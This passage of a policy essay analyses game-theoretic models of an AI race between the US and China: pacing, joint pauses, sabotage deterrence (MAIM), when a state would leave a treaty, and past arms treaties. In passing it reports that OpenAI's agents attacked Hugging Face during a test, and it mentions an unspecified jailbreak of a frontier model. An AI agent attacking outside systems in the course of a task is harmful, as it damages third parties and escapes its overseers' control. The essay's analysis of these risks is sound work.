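where *E* = *e*^(−(*r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ*)*L*). The first part is what the cheat earns before its rival responds, and the second is what it earns afterwards. Pacing lasts only if cheating is worth no more than pacing, so the longest tolerable lag is the one at which *B*(*L*) equals 0.400.

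At a hazard of 0.9, the equation is (1 − *E*)/2.4 + *E*/2.9 = 0.4. This gives *E* ≈ 0.232, and since *E* = *e*^(−2.4*L*), the longest lag is about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the equation is (1 − *E*)/2.1 + *E*/2.6 = 0.4. This gives *E* ≈ 0.832, and since *E* = *e*^(−2.1*L*), the longest lag is about 0.09 units.

| Hazard | Value of both racing | Value of both pacing | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
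|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | 0.333 or less | 0.400 | Any |

A unit of model time has no fixed length. If it were a year, the two lags would be about seven months and one month, and the chance of disaster in the first year of racing would be 59% and 45% respectively. If it were ten years, the longer lag would be about six years and the shorter about ten and a half months, with hazards of 9% and 6% a year. In both cases, lowering the hazard by a third shortens the tolerable lag to a seventh of its length.

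The calculation implies that two governments can tolerate slow detection if they think the danger is extreme, because neither wants to race much, but need to catch a breach quickly if they think it is moderate. An inspection system that was fast enough under one president may therefore be too slow under a successor who worries less.

Fudenberg and Koh point to embedded evaluators, like those in Amodei's plan, as a way to shorten the lag. The model probably understates the value of early reports because it treats an undeployed system as harmless. Systems can do harm before deployment, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

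The "only pacing" row needs qualifying once there is a lag, because joint racing then remains an equilibrium at every hazard, in the weak sense that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. When two firms race side by side, the danger comes from whichever is in front, so a firm that drops back loses profit without making anybody safer. Even a very high hazard may therefore not end a race unless both firms slow down together.

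### Stopping first or stopping second

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that a joint pause would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange. In this companion model, a firm that stops can't start again. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both firms stop.

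If each firm sees at once when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the frontier beyond the point where a firm would stop if it believed its rival was frozen at the same level. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. The race therefore ends, but it may end too late. In one of the paper's examples, two firms share a prize that grows with their own technology, and the more advanced firm gets the larger share. With the values used for one of the paper's charts, two firms that agreed to stop together would do so at time 1.0, having run a 22% risk of disaster. Competing firms can continue until time 3.5, by which point the risk is 78%.

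Slow information can keep a race from ever ending. When news of a stop takes too long to arrive, a firm that stops alone falls behind and still faces the risk of disaster from its rival's racing, so it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. When news arrives faster, the race eventually stops in every equilibrium, but each firm wants proof that the other has stopped before it stops too.

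Fudenberg and Koh also considered a firm that suspects its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop. In a setting dangerous enough that each firm wants to stop if the other does, every equilibrium ends in disaster when the firms have little trust that their rival is not a fanatic. When trust is intermediate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

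Raising transparency to an intermediate level can be harmful. With better monitoring, a firm loses less by waiting to see whether its rival stops, so both firms are tempted to wait. If monitoring improves further, each firm again has an incentive to stop first, because its rival will respond almost at once. A US-China arrangement that lets each side learn a little more about the other would therefore not necessarily lead to restraint, and it might need to include a commitment by both to slow down on the same day.

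### Why a larger catastrophe may not stop a race

A fragmented regime could also end suddenly, when one state deploys a dangerous system because it expects its rival to do so. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled that moment. The prize is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can match people at essentially any intellectual task. Two players are close to building it. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, with probability *π*, gets a safe system worth *V*. With probability 1 − *π* the system causes a global disaster that costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

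leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, because a player there deploys despite expecting a net loss.

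Suppose, with invented numbers, that *I* is 1, *π* is 80% and *D* is 10. The region then runs from 1.25 to 3.75. If the system is worth 2, the leader expects a payoff of −1.4 and the follower −2, so both want to lead. Doubling *D* to 20 widens the region, because the lower threshold stays at 1.25 while the upper one rises to 6.25.

Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works differently. A state that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. In his AGI race, a state that holds back suffers the disaster anyway.

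This assumes that the rival will deploy if the first player doesn't. If both wait in the invented example, there is no disaster and each gets 0, which is better than −1.4. A player that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found stable cooperation in a model where players choose whether to race, but he treats the race as already under way. His result is therefore a reason to doubt that fear alone will stop a race once it has started, but a much weaker reason to think that states can't avoid one.

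Distrust of a rival's safety work strengthens the incentive to race. A player that thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70% gains an extra 0.1 × *D* by deploying first. In the example this is 1, which covers the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the prize were almost worthless. The governments most worried about catastrophe could therefore be the most eager to win, if they also think their rivals are careless.

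Tan's main remedy is to share the prize, because leading is less attractive if the second player gets a fraction *S* of it. In the example, a share of 40% would be enough to delay deployment until the players' combined benefits outweighed the danger to both. He is more doubtful about inspections, which he expects to calm the early years of a race but also to warn a lagging state that its rival is nearly finished. That state might then rush out an unsafe system of its own.

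He also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will fail to slow the race. Events after the Hugging Face attack count slightly against this, since Amodei cited the attack when he called for pacing and Anthropic later delayed a training run. The delay lasted only six weeks and involved one company, so it falls well short of refuting the prediction.

### Restraint by threat of sabotage

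States might restrain each other even under a fragmented regime with no agreement between them. In 2025 AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

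MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes threats that escalate from covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks, and then to hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. Small early steps give the other side a chance to back down and let the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can damage it. The prisoner's dilemma from the beginning gives a rough estimate of how likely sabotage must be to succeed. Racing alone was worth 5 and joint pacing 3. If successful sabotage leaves the racer with nothing, a chance of success above 40% deters racing, because the racer's expected payoff falls below 3.

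Both parts of that chance are doubtful. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argued that the proposal understates how hard it is to see a rival's progress. Satellites can photograph data centres but not better training algorithms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argued that attacks on data centres can delay progress but probably can't stop it, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers pass today's frontier without huge data centres. They also noted that even states with strong cyber forces have rarely managed severe, targeted damage in wartime.

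If defences improve, missiles may be the only means of attack left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a government could wrongly conclude that its rival is training a very advanced system in a particular building, and fire on it. Deterrence also requires every important decision-maker to believe that the others will carry out their threats, and one of them may not believe it.

The threat must also be worth carrying out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sabotage has a 40% chance of restoring the balance, which is worth 3 to the saboteur instead of 0, and a 5% chance of starting a war, with a loss of 30. On average, the saboteur gains 1.2 from the chance of restoring the balance and loses 1.5 from the risk of war, so the threat is not believable. If the alternative to balance is domination by the rival, worth −5 instead of 0, the average gain rises to 3.2 and the threat becomes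 believable. MAIM therefore works best between states that are already convinced a lead in AI would be decisive, but these states also have the strongest reason to race in secret.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could make the situation safer. This is a fair answer to people who think states would be calm without MAIM. It is a weaker argument against a treaty with inspections, which would give states much of the view into each other's AI projects that MAIM lacks and make them less likely to bomb the wrong building. A standoff might still gain time for safety research and negotiation. An open race also raises the risk of nuclear escalation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum were unsure whether a standoff would raise it more.

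### Whether racing is in a state's interest

The models assume a value for winning, but people disagree about what winning is worth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against the case for racing, say its supporters believe that AGI will soon be feasible, that whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), that national security depends on who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

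Supporters add that a slowdown would delay safety as well as AI's benefits, because safety researchers need powerful systems both to study and to help with their research. Fudenberg and Koh's model can't test this, because its safety line advances at rate *g* whatever the firms do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a race leaves researchers less time with each generation of AI. If development goes twice as fast, the next, more dangerous generation arrives in half the time. They also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, because a small lead may not be enough and a rival could steal the winning model or sabotage the project.

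They express the argument as three versions of one game. The table gives one state's payoffs, and only their order is meant to matter.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With a higher risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about a decisive advantage too | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, racing is never worse than refraining, but it is no longer always better. If the rival refrains, both choices give 3, and if the rival races, racing gives 1 instead of 0. A state that took its rival's behaviour as fixed would lose nothing by racing, and would expect to gain if it had any doubt that the rival would refrain.

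So the case against racing depends on whether restraint by one state makes restraint by the other more likely. Let *p* be the chance that the rival refrains if this state refrains, and *q* the chance that it refrains if this state races. Refraining is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 1 + 2*q*. If *q* is 30%, refraining is better when *p* is above about 53%. Taking the numbers literally, for refraining to be the better choice, a state would have to believe its own restraint raised the chance of the rival's by more than about 23 percentage points.

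Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state has substantial influence over whether its rival races, since a state that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider that certainty unrealistic. In 2025 they saw no race to AGI yet, because governments were investing relatively little at the frontier, researchers moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models.

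That description is harder to accept at the end of 2026. By their definition, a racing state avoids limits on its own development and tries to slow its competitors. The United States has tightened its chip controls on China, and Trump has refused to slow AI development. Neither proves that Washington is racing to AGI, since export controls have other purposes and Trump has also announced joint guardrails. But Beijing has to judge American intentions from actions like these, which probably make it think the United States is less likely to hold back.

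Keeping a lead is easy to confuse with racing, but it is a more defensible aim. A leader can use its advantage to take more precautions, as in Armstrong's model, or to pause first, as Lifland advises. But the export controls and secrecy that preserve the lead also make it harder for the other side to believe in the pause. A leader that wants restraint to last may have to decide how much of its advantage to give up in order to be believed.

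## Working out when a state that falls behind would leave

A lagging state may leave an agreement for any of three reasons. It may expect to do better outside the agreement. It may object to staying permanently behind the leader, even if it gains from the agreement, as Japan did when it abandoned the interwar naval limits. Or it may expect the gap to grow until the leader no longer needs to keep its promises.

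### What leaving is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if the lagging state stays in the agreement and 15% if it leaves and a race begins. A catastrophe is worth 0 to it, winning the race is worth 2 and losing is worth 0.3. If its chance of winning is *p*, leaving is worth

0.85 × (2*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)).

With a 20% chance of winning, leaving is worth 0.544. Staying is worth 0.98 times the state's share, meaning whatever the agreement gives it. The state therefore stays if its share is 0.6, which makes staying worth 0.588, but leaves if its share is 0.5, which makes staying worth 0.490. If its chance of winning rises to 35%, leaving is worth 0.761 and the state leaves with either share.

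| Chance of winning outside (invented) | Value of leaving | Smallest share that keeps the state in |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.327 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.544 | 0.56 |
| 35% | 0.761 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.978 | 1.00 |

Falling behind therefore doesn't in itself make a state leave. A state with almost no chance of winning has little to gain by leaving, so it will accept a small share. The greater risk is that a state that is behind but catching up will leave, because each extra ten percentage points in its chance of winning add about 0.15 to the share it needs to stay.

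The state's decision also depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is outside the agreement. With a 20% chance of winning and a share of 0.6, it stays if it puts that risk above about 8%. If its chance of winning is 35%, the threshold rises to 34%. A government that is closing the gap may therefore leave even if it believes a race would be quite dangerous.

The leader can leave too. If the lagging state has a 20% chance of winning, the leader has 80%, and by the same formula it needs a share of 1.44 to stay. Together the two states need about 2.0, however the chances are split between them. If the agreement produces more than that, some division will satisfy both. The difficulty is finding that division and keeping to it as the chances change.

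### Rank and broken promises

In the analysis so far, the lagging state cares only about its own payoff. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states also worry about relative gains, because a partner that gains more today may use its advantage against them later. He wrote a state's utility as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap.

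In this example, the lagging state has a 20% chance of winning and a share of 0.6, and *k* is 0.2. If the leader gets 1.4 inside the agreement, staying is worth 0.431 to the lagging state and leaving is worth 0.371, so it stays. If the leader's payoff rises to 2 and the lagging state's remains 0.6, the value of staying falls to 0.314 and the lagging state leaves, even though the leader's payoff has risen and no one's has fallen.

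Concern about rank can also keep a state in an agreement. In this example the leader would probably win a race, so leaving would on average produce a wider gap than staying in an agreement that gave the leader only 1.4. A government that minds being second should prefer an agreement that slows the leader and object to one that preserves the leader's advantage.

The commitment problem would remain even if nobody cared about rank. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argued that one reason states fight, even when a settlement would leave both better off, is that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Its rival may prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause the same breakdown in several kinds of conflict. If power shifts slowly,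 the rising state can compensate its rival as it happens. If power shifts quickly, no concession the rising state can make now would make up for what its rival is about to lose.

The invented example shows how this could end an AI agreement. Suppose the lagging state has a 35% chance of winning if it leaves this year but only 20% if it leaves next year. The leader offers it a share of 0.8 and keeps 1.4. Both would be better off than in a race. For the lagging state, staying is worth 0.784 and leaving is worth 0.761. But next year the leader could cut the share to 0.56 and the lagging state would still stay, because leaving would be worth only 0.544. If most of the benefits arrive after the cut, a lagging state that expects it should value the offer at about 0.55 and leave now.

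This can happen even when both sides are honest. The leading state may intend to pay, but a later government will decide whether to continue, and both sides know it will have less reason to. Promising larger payments doesn't help if the lagging state doesn't believe they will be made.

AI may be unusually prone to the problem, because a lead that stays the same in months can grow in capability. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead. If capability doubles every seven months, its systems are twice as capable as its rival's. If using AI to do AI research shortens the doubling time to three and a half months, the leader's systems are four times as capable, though the rival is still seven months behind.

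### Why agreements among many states tend to be small

With more than two states, a member may also leave because the others will keep protecting it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) asked which agreements would last if every state could join or leave freely. In his analysis, an agreement lasts if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

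In a simple version, all states are identical, and each unit of restraint by any state is worth 1 to every state. Supplying *q* units costs a state *q*²/2. A state acting alone supplies 1 unit. Each member of an agreement among *k* states supplies *k* units, because it counts the benefit to all *k* members. With ten states, the payoffs are as follows.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
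|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

If four states belong, each gets 14, but a state that leaves gets 15.5 as an outsider to the remaining three, so one leaves. If three belong, each gets 11.5 and would get the same by leaving, so none has a reason to go. The agreement therefore settles at three members, whether there are ten states or a hundred. All ten states together would get 95 if none cooperated and 500 if they cooperated fully. The agreement of three raises the total to 143, achieving about 12% of the possible gain.

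Barrett also considered benefits that diminish as restraint increases. Many states may then stay in an agreement, but only if full cooperation would leave them little better off than having no agreement. If cooperation would benefit them greatly, an agreement that lasts will have few members or achieve little.

Barrett's result is discouraging for the MIRI draft, which needs nearly every state to take part. It is less discouraging for a treaty between the United States and China, because in the same model two states on their own both prefer to stay. How serious the result is for AI therefore depends on how many countries can build frontier systems, and that number will probably grow.

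Two of his assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that each state's restraint adds to the total protection, so a state that leaves still enjoys most of what the others supply. If a single reckless developer could cause a global catastrophe, a state that left would destroy much of the protection it hoped to enjoy for free, which is a reason to stay. The second is that states gain nothing by getting ahead of one another, but a state may leave an AI agreement because it hopes to do just that.

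### The leader pauses and the lagging state races

Hope of winning is central to the model in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which concerns two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- *Δ* is the capability gap between the leader and the lagging state.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
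- *C* is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1. It may be larger than 1.
- *σ* is technological uncertainty. When it is high, a lead in capability says less about who will win.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*Δ*/*σ*)). A state that races has a safety level *s* of 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. Racing also makes a state faster, by an amount that depends on *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*.

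If the leader pauses, the lagging state does better by pausing too whenever

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Similar formulas show when each state would pause if its rival pauses and if its rival races. Together they give four outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they may both race or both pause, as in the stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the lagging state races.

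The next table applies the formulas with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, values Roussel and colleagues use for one of their charts.

| Gap *Δ* | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

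Subversion occurs only when the leader is far enough ahead to have more than about a 79% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. At a gap of 0.2, the lagging state has a 12% chance of winning if both pause and a 38% chance if it races alone. With *C* at 2, racing is worth 0.21 to the lagging state and pausing is worth 0.12. The leader still prefers to pause because it would probably win anyway and doesn't want to add to the danger.

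The leader might not pause for long. If the lagging state closed half the gap, *Δ* would be 0.1, and at the same *C* of 2 both states would race. The model has only one move, so Roussel and colleagues don't analyse what happens next, but the table suggests that Subversion could lead to an open race.

The lagging state has more reason to join the pause if the winner's prize is smaller. If *W* falls to 0.7, so that a safe loser gets 0.3, the lagging state at a gap of 0.2 joins once *C* reaches 2.2 instead of 3.6. A state also has more reason to stay if a catastrophe would be worse for it. The invented example counted a catastrophe as 0, only slightly worse than losing. If it counted as −2, the state with a 35% chance of winning would value leaving at 0.461 and staying with a share of 0.6 at 0.548, so it would stay.

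The 15% risk is an assumption, and the results are sensitive to it. Roussel and colleagues defend it with surveys of AI researchers, including the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, but the answers fit many other figures as well as 15%. In the model, the risk figure also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. At a gap of 0.2, the lagging state pauses with the leader only if *C* is at least 5.9 when the risk is 5%, or at least 1.8 when the risk is 30%.

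Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see loss of control as costly, so a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence is thin. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. None of this measures how Beijing sees the danger, or how Beijing or Washington would weigh it against falling behind.

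The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. A Flemish public research fund paid for the work. Two of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. This affiliation matters more for the claim about changing opinion than for the formulas, which readers can check.

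### When the leader stays out

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, reach nearly the opposite result about which states are hard to keep in an agreement. The hardware is a proposed security processor that would be attached to an AI chip and could prove how the owner has used the chip or block forbidden uses. They built a small game-theoretic model to test whether a treaty that relied on this hardware would last.

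Cooperation is worth 1 to each state. Winning a race is worth *U*, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* is a state's chance of winning after it breaks the treaty first, the treaty holds when

*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie's example sets *U* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, so a state would gain by cheating only if its chance of winning were above 74%. They think quick detection would usually keep the chance well below that. If *d* is high enough, the treaty holds whatever the chance of winning. They give this cutoff as 1/*U*, which is 67% in the example, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/*U*, which is 33%. The corrected cutoff makes the treaty look somewhat sturdier.

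The same inequality applies to the decision to join. A lagging state with a 20% chance of winning expects 0.27 outside and 1 inside, so it should be eager to join. A leader with an 80% chance expects 1.08 outside and should refuse. Aarne and Petrie write that joining may still suit a state that far ahead, given plausible values, but their own example values favor staying out. The leader would join only if it valued winning at less than about 1.39 or put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%.

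The two models differ mainly in what the lagging state gets from an agreement. Aarne and Petrie assume a very equal treaty, in which both states receive a payoff of 1 however far apart they started. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a joint pause leaves the ranking unchanged, so the lagging state still expects to lose. An agreement that shares the benefits equally may therefore lead the leader to leave, while one that preserves the leader's advantage may lead the lagging state to leave. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the lagging state could offer concessions to bring the leader in. It is so much better off inside the agreement that it could make concessions and still benefit, but each one would reduce its own reason to stay.

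Trump's public position resembles that of the leader in their game. When he played down calls for a slowdown in September 2026, he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Taken literally, that puts *W* at 1. He has also called the technology "almost completely good", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported, which suggests he thinks the danger is low. A leader with those beliefs has little reason to sign an equal treaty. He may be exaggerating for effect, and he did agree to some safety talks with Xi, but the United States has given up almost nothing for them so far.

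### What China objects to

China's reaction to Amodei's pacing plan gives some idea of how a lagging state reads such an offer. In his essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep its controls on chip sales and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan noted in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

Two days after the essay appeared, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The phrase "Cold War playbook" came from an editorial in the state-run *Global Times*, which said the essay was full of provisions to contain China. In an article published the same weekend, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, complained that some countries used their advantages in AI to restrict others' access to advanced technology in the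 name of national security, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, which drew on the Washington Post.

These are complaints about relative position, and governments often make them to improve their terms. But they are reasonable given the numbers in the invented example. If slowing down under the plan left China with only the 0.3 that a loser gets, staying would be worth 0.294, and even a 5% chance of winning would make leaving the better choice.

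Chinese officials have not rejected safety measures as such. Guo said all parties should work together, and ABC News reported that the head of the state security ministry had called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described the difficulty as Beijing sees it. If the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

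How much China could gain by refusing depends partly on how far behind it is. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. That average is shorter than Trump's estimate of at least a year. According to ABC News, Chinese models are by some measures as capable as American ones and often cheaper to use.

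A short gap in released models doesn't prove that China would do well in a race. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. If the accusation is right, part of China's progress depends on access to American models and would slow if that access ended. The measured gap would then make China's chance of winning alone look better than it is. Companies also don't release some models, so the gap between the best systems could be wider or narrower than public comparisons show.

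### How chip controls affect the decision

American chip controls are meant to lower China's chance of winning. In the invented example, when that chance falls from 35% to 20%, the share needed to keep the lagging state in the agreement falls from 0.78 to 0.56. A hawk could therefore argue that the controls reduce what the United States must offer China to keep it in an agreement, because a rival with worse prospects outside will accept less.

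That argument works best if the controls have already had their effect. If Beijing expects them to tighten and its prospects to worsen, it faces the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe. It would do better to race this year than to wait, and it has little reason to trust a share that Washington could cut later. The tightening just before the Shenzhen meeting may have had ordinary administrative causes, but it can't have made promises of future access easier to believe.

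The United States has licensed some sales to China despite the controls, including sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to VOA. Bessent has said that the aim is to "de-risk, not to decouple", The Straits Times reported. Washington can offer licences in a negotiation, but it can withdraw them much faster than China can replace the chips. China has responded by developing its own processors. If they become good enough, the controls will have less effect on its chance of winning, and an offer to lift them will be worth less in a negotiation.

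Lee pointed out that each government wants to make sure the other cannot control a technology it depends on. A common limit on AI wouldn't remove that fear, and might increase it if the limit froze the chip supply in its current state.

### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026, other countries learned how quickly they could lose access to American AI. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control order it received on 12 June. The order suspended access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. Its other models remained available.

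The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way to get around the model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It thought this was a poor reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, though it agreed that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

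A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which called it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. American controls had previously focused on the chips and tools that power AI (LBC, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*). In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed and restored Fable worldwide, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

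The interruption lasted less than three weeks and broke no treaty, since Washington had never promised other countries access. The order also affected Americans, at least at first, but it made no exception for allies. Semafor's *US' Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reported that European leaders united in calling for frontier models of their own. Austria instead urged the European Union to explore hosting Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*.

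This matters for a coordinated regime because access to the leader's models is one of the main things the regime could offer a state without frontier companies. In the invented example, a state with a 20% chance of winning stays for a share of 0.6. If the leader cut off its access, that share would fall to 0.3. The state would leave if it thought the chance of a cutoff was above about 15%.

Most European countries have a much smaller chance of winning a race than that, so they have less to gain by leaving and are more likely to build capacity while they are still members. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) argues that states that rely entirely on one power's AI for critical infrastructure give that power leverage over their choices, and that building their own security capability preserves their autonomy. Building capacity would also increase the share they need to stay in an agreement.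 If Europe's own models raised its chance of winning from 5% to 10%, the share it needed would rise from 0.33 to 0.41.

European researchers disagreed about whether building such models was realistic. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted joint investment in models, chips and energy-efficient computing, following the example of Airbus. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral, the French AI company, had fallen far behind and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough power generation.

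Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. The threats are essential to his proposal because a contract with Anthropic would not by itself have kept Fable running in June. The company had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers.

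## Checking the reasoning against treaties that states left or kept

Six treaties offer a rough check on this reasoning. States have left five of them, and no state has left the sixth.

| Treaty | What it limits | Who left | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Large warships | Japan | 29 December 1934 | 31 December 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Spread of nuclear weapons | North Korea | 12 March 1993, suspended, then revived on 10 January 2003 | 11 January 2003 by its own account |
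| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Greenhouse gases from rich countries | Canada | 15 December 2011 | 15 December 2012 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Missile defences | United States | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| Landmine ban (1997) | Anti-personnel mines | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland | June to August 2025 | December 2025 to February 2026 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Nobody | – | – |

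### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had large battleship programmes and shaky economies. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop building and specifying which ships to scrap. The resulting treaty capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, or battleships and battlecruisers (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a 5:5:3 ratio, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

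In return for accepting the smallest share of the three, Japan got Article XIX, which barred the three powers from building new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. An American fleet sailing to fight Japan would then have had no strong port near the battle, so a navy three-fifths the size of America's might be enough to defend Japan's home waters. A history of the naval treaties published by the U.S. Naval Institute treats this exchange as the core of the bargain. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's cables, so Hughes knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept.

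Japan was behind in ships and much further behind in industry, and many of its naval officers never accepted the ratio. When the government agreed to 60%, Vice Admiral Kanji Kato, who wanted at least 70%, swore that "war with America starts today!" *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how opposition grew in the 1920s, especially on the Naval General Staff, while the Navy Ministry's leaders continued to support limits.

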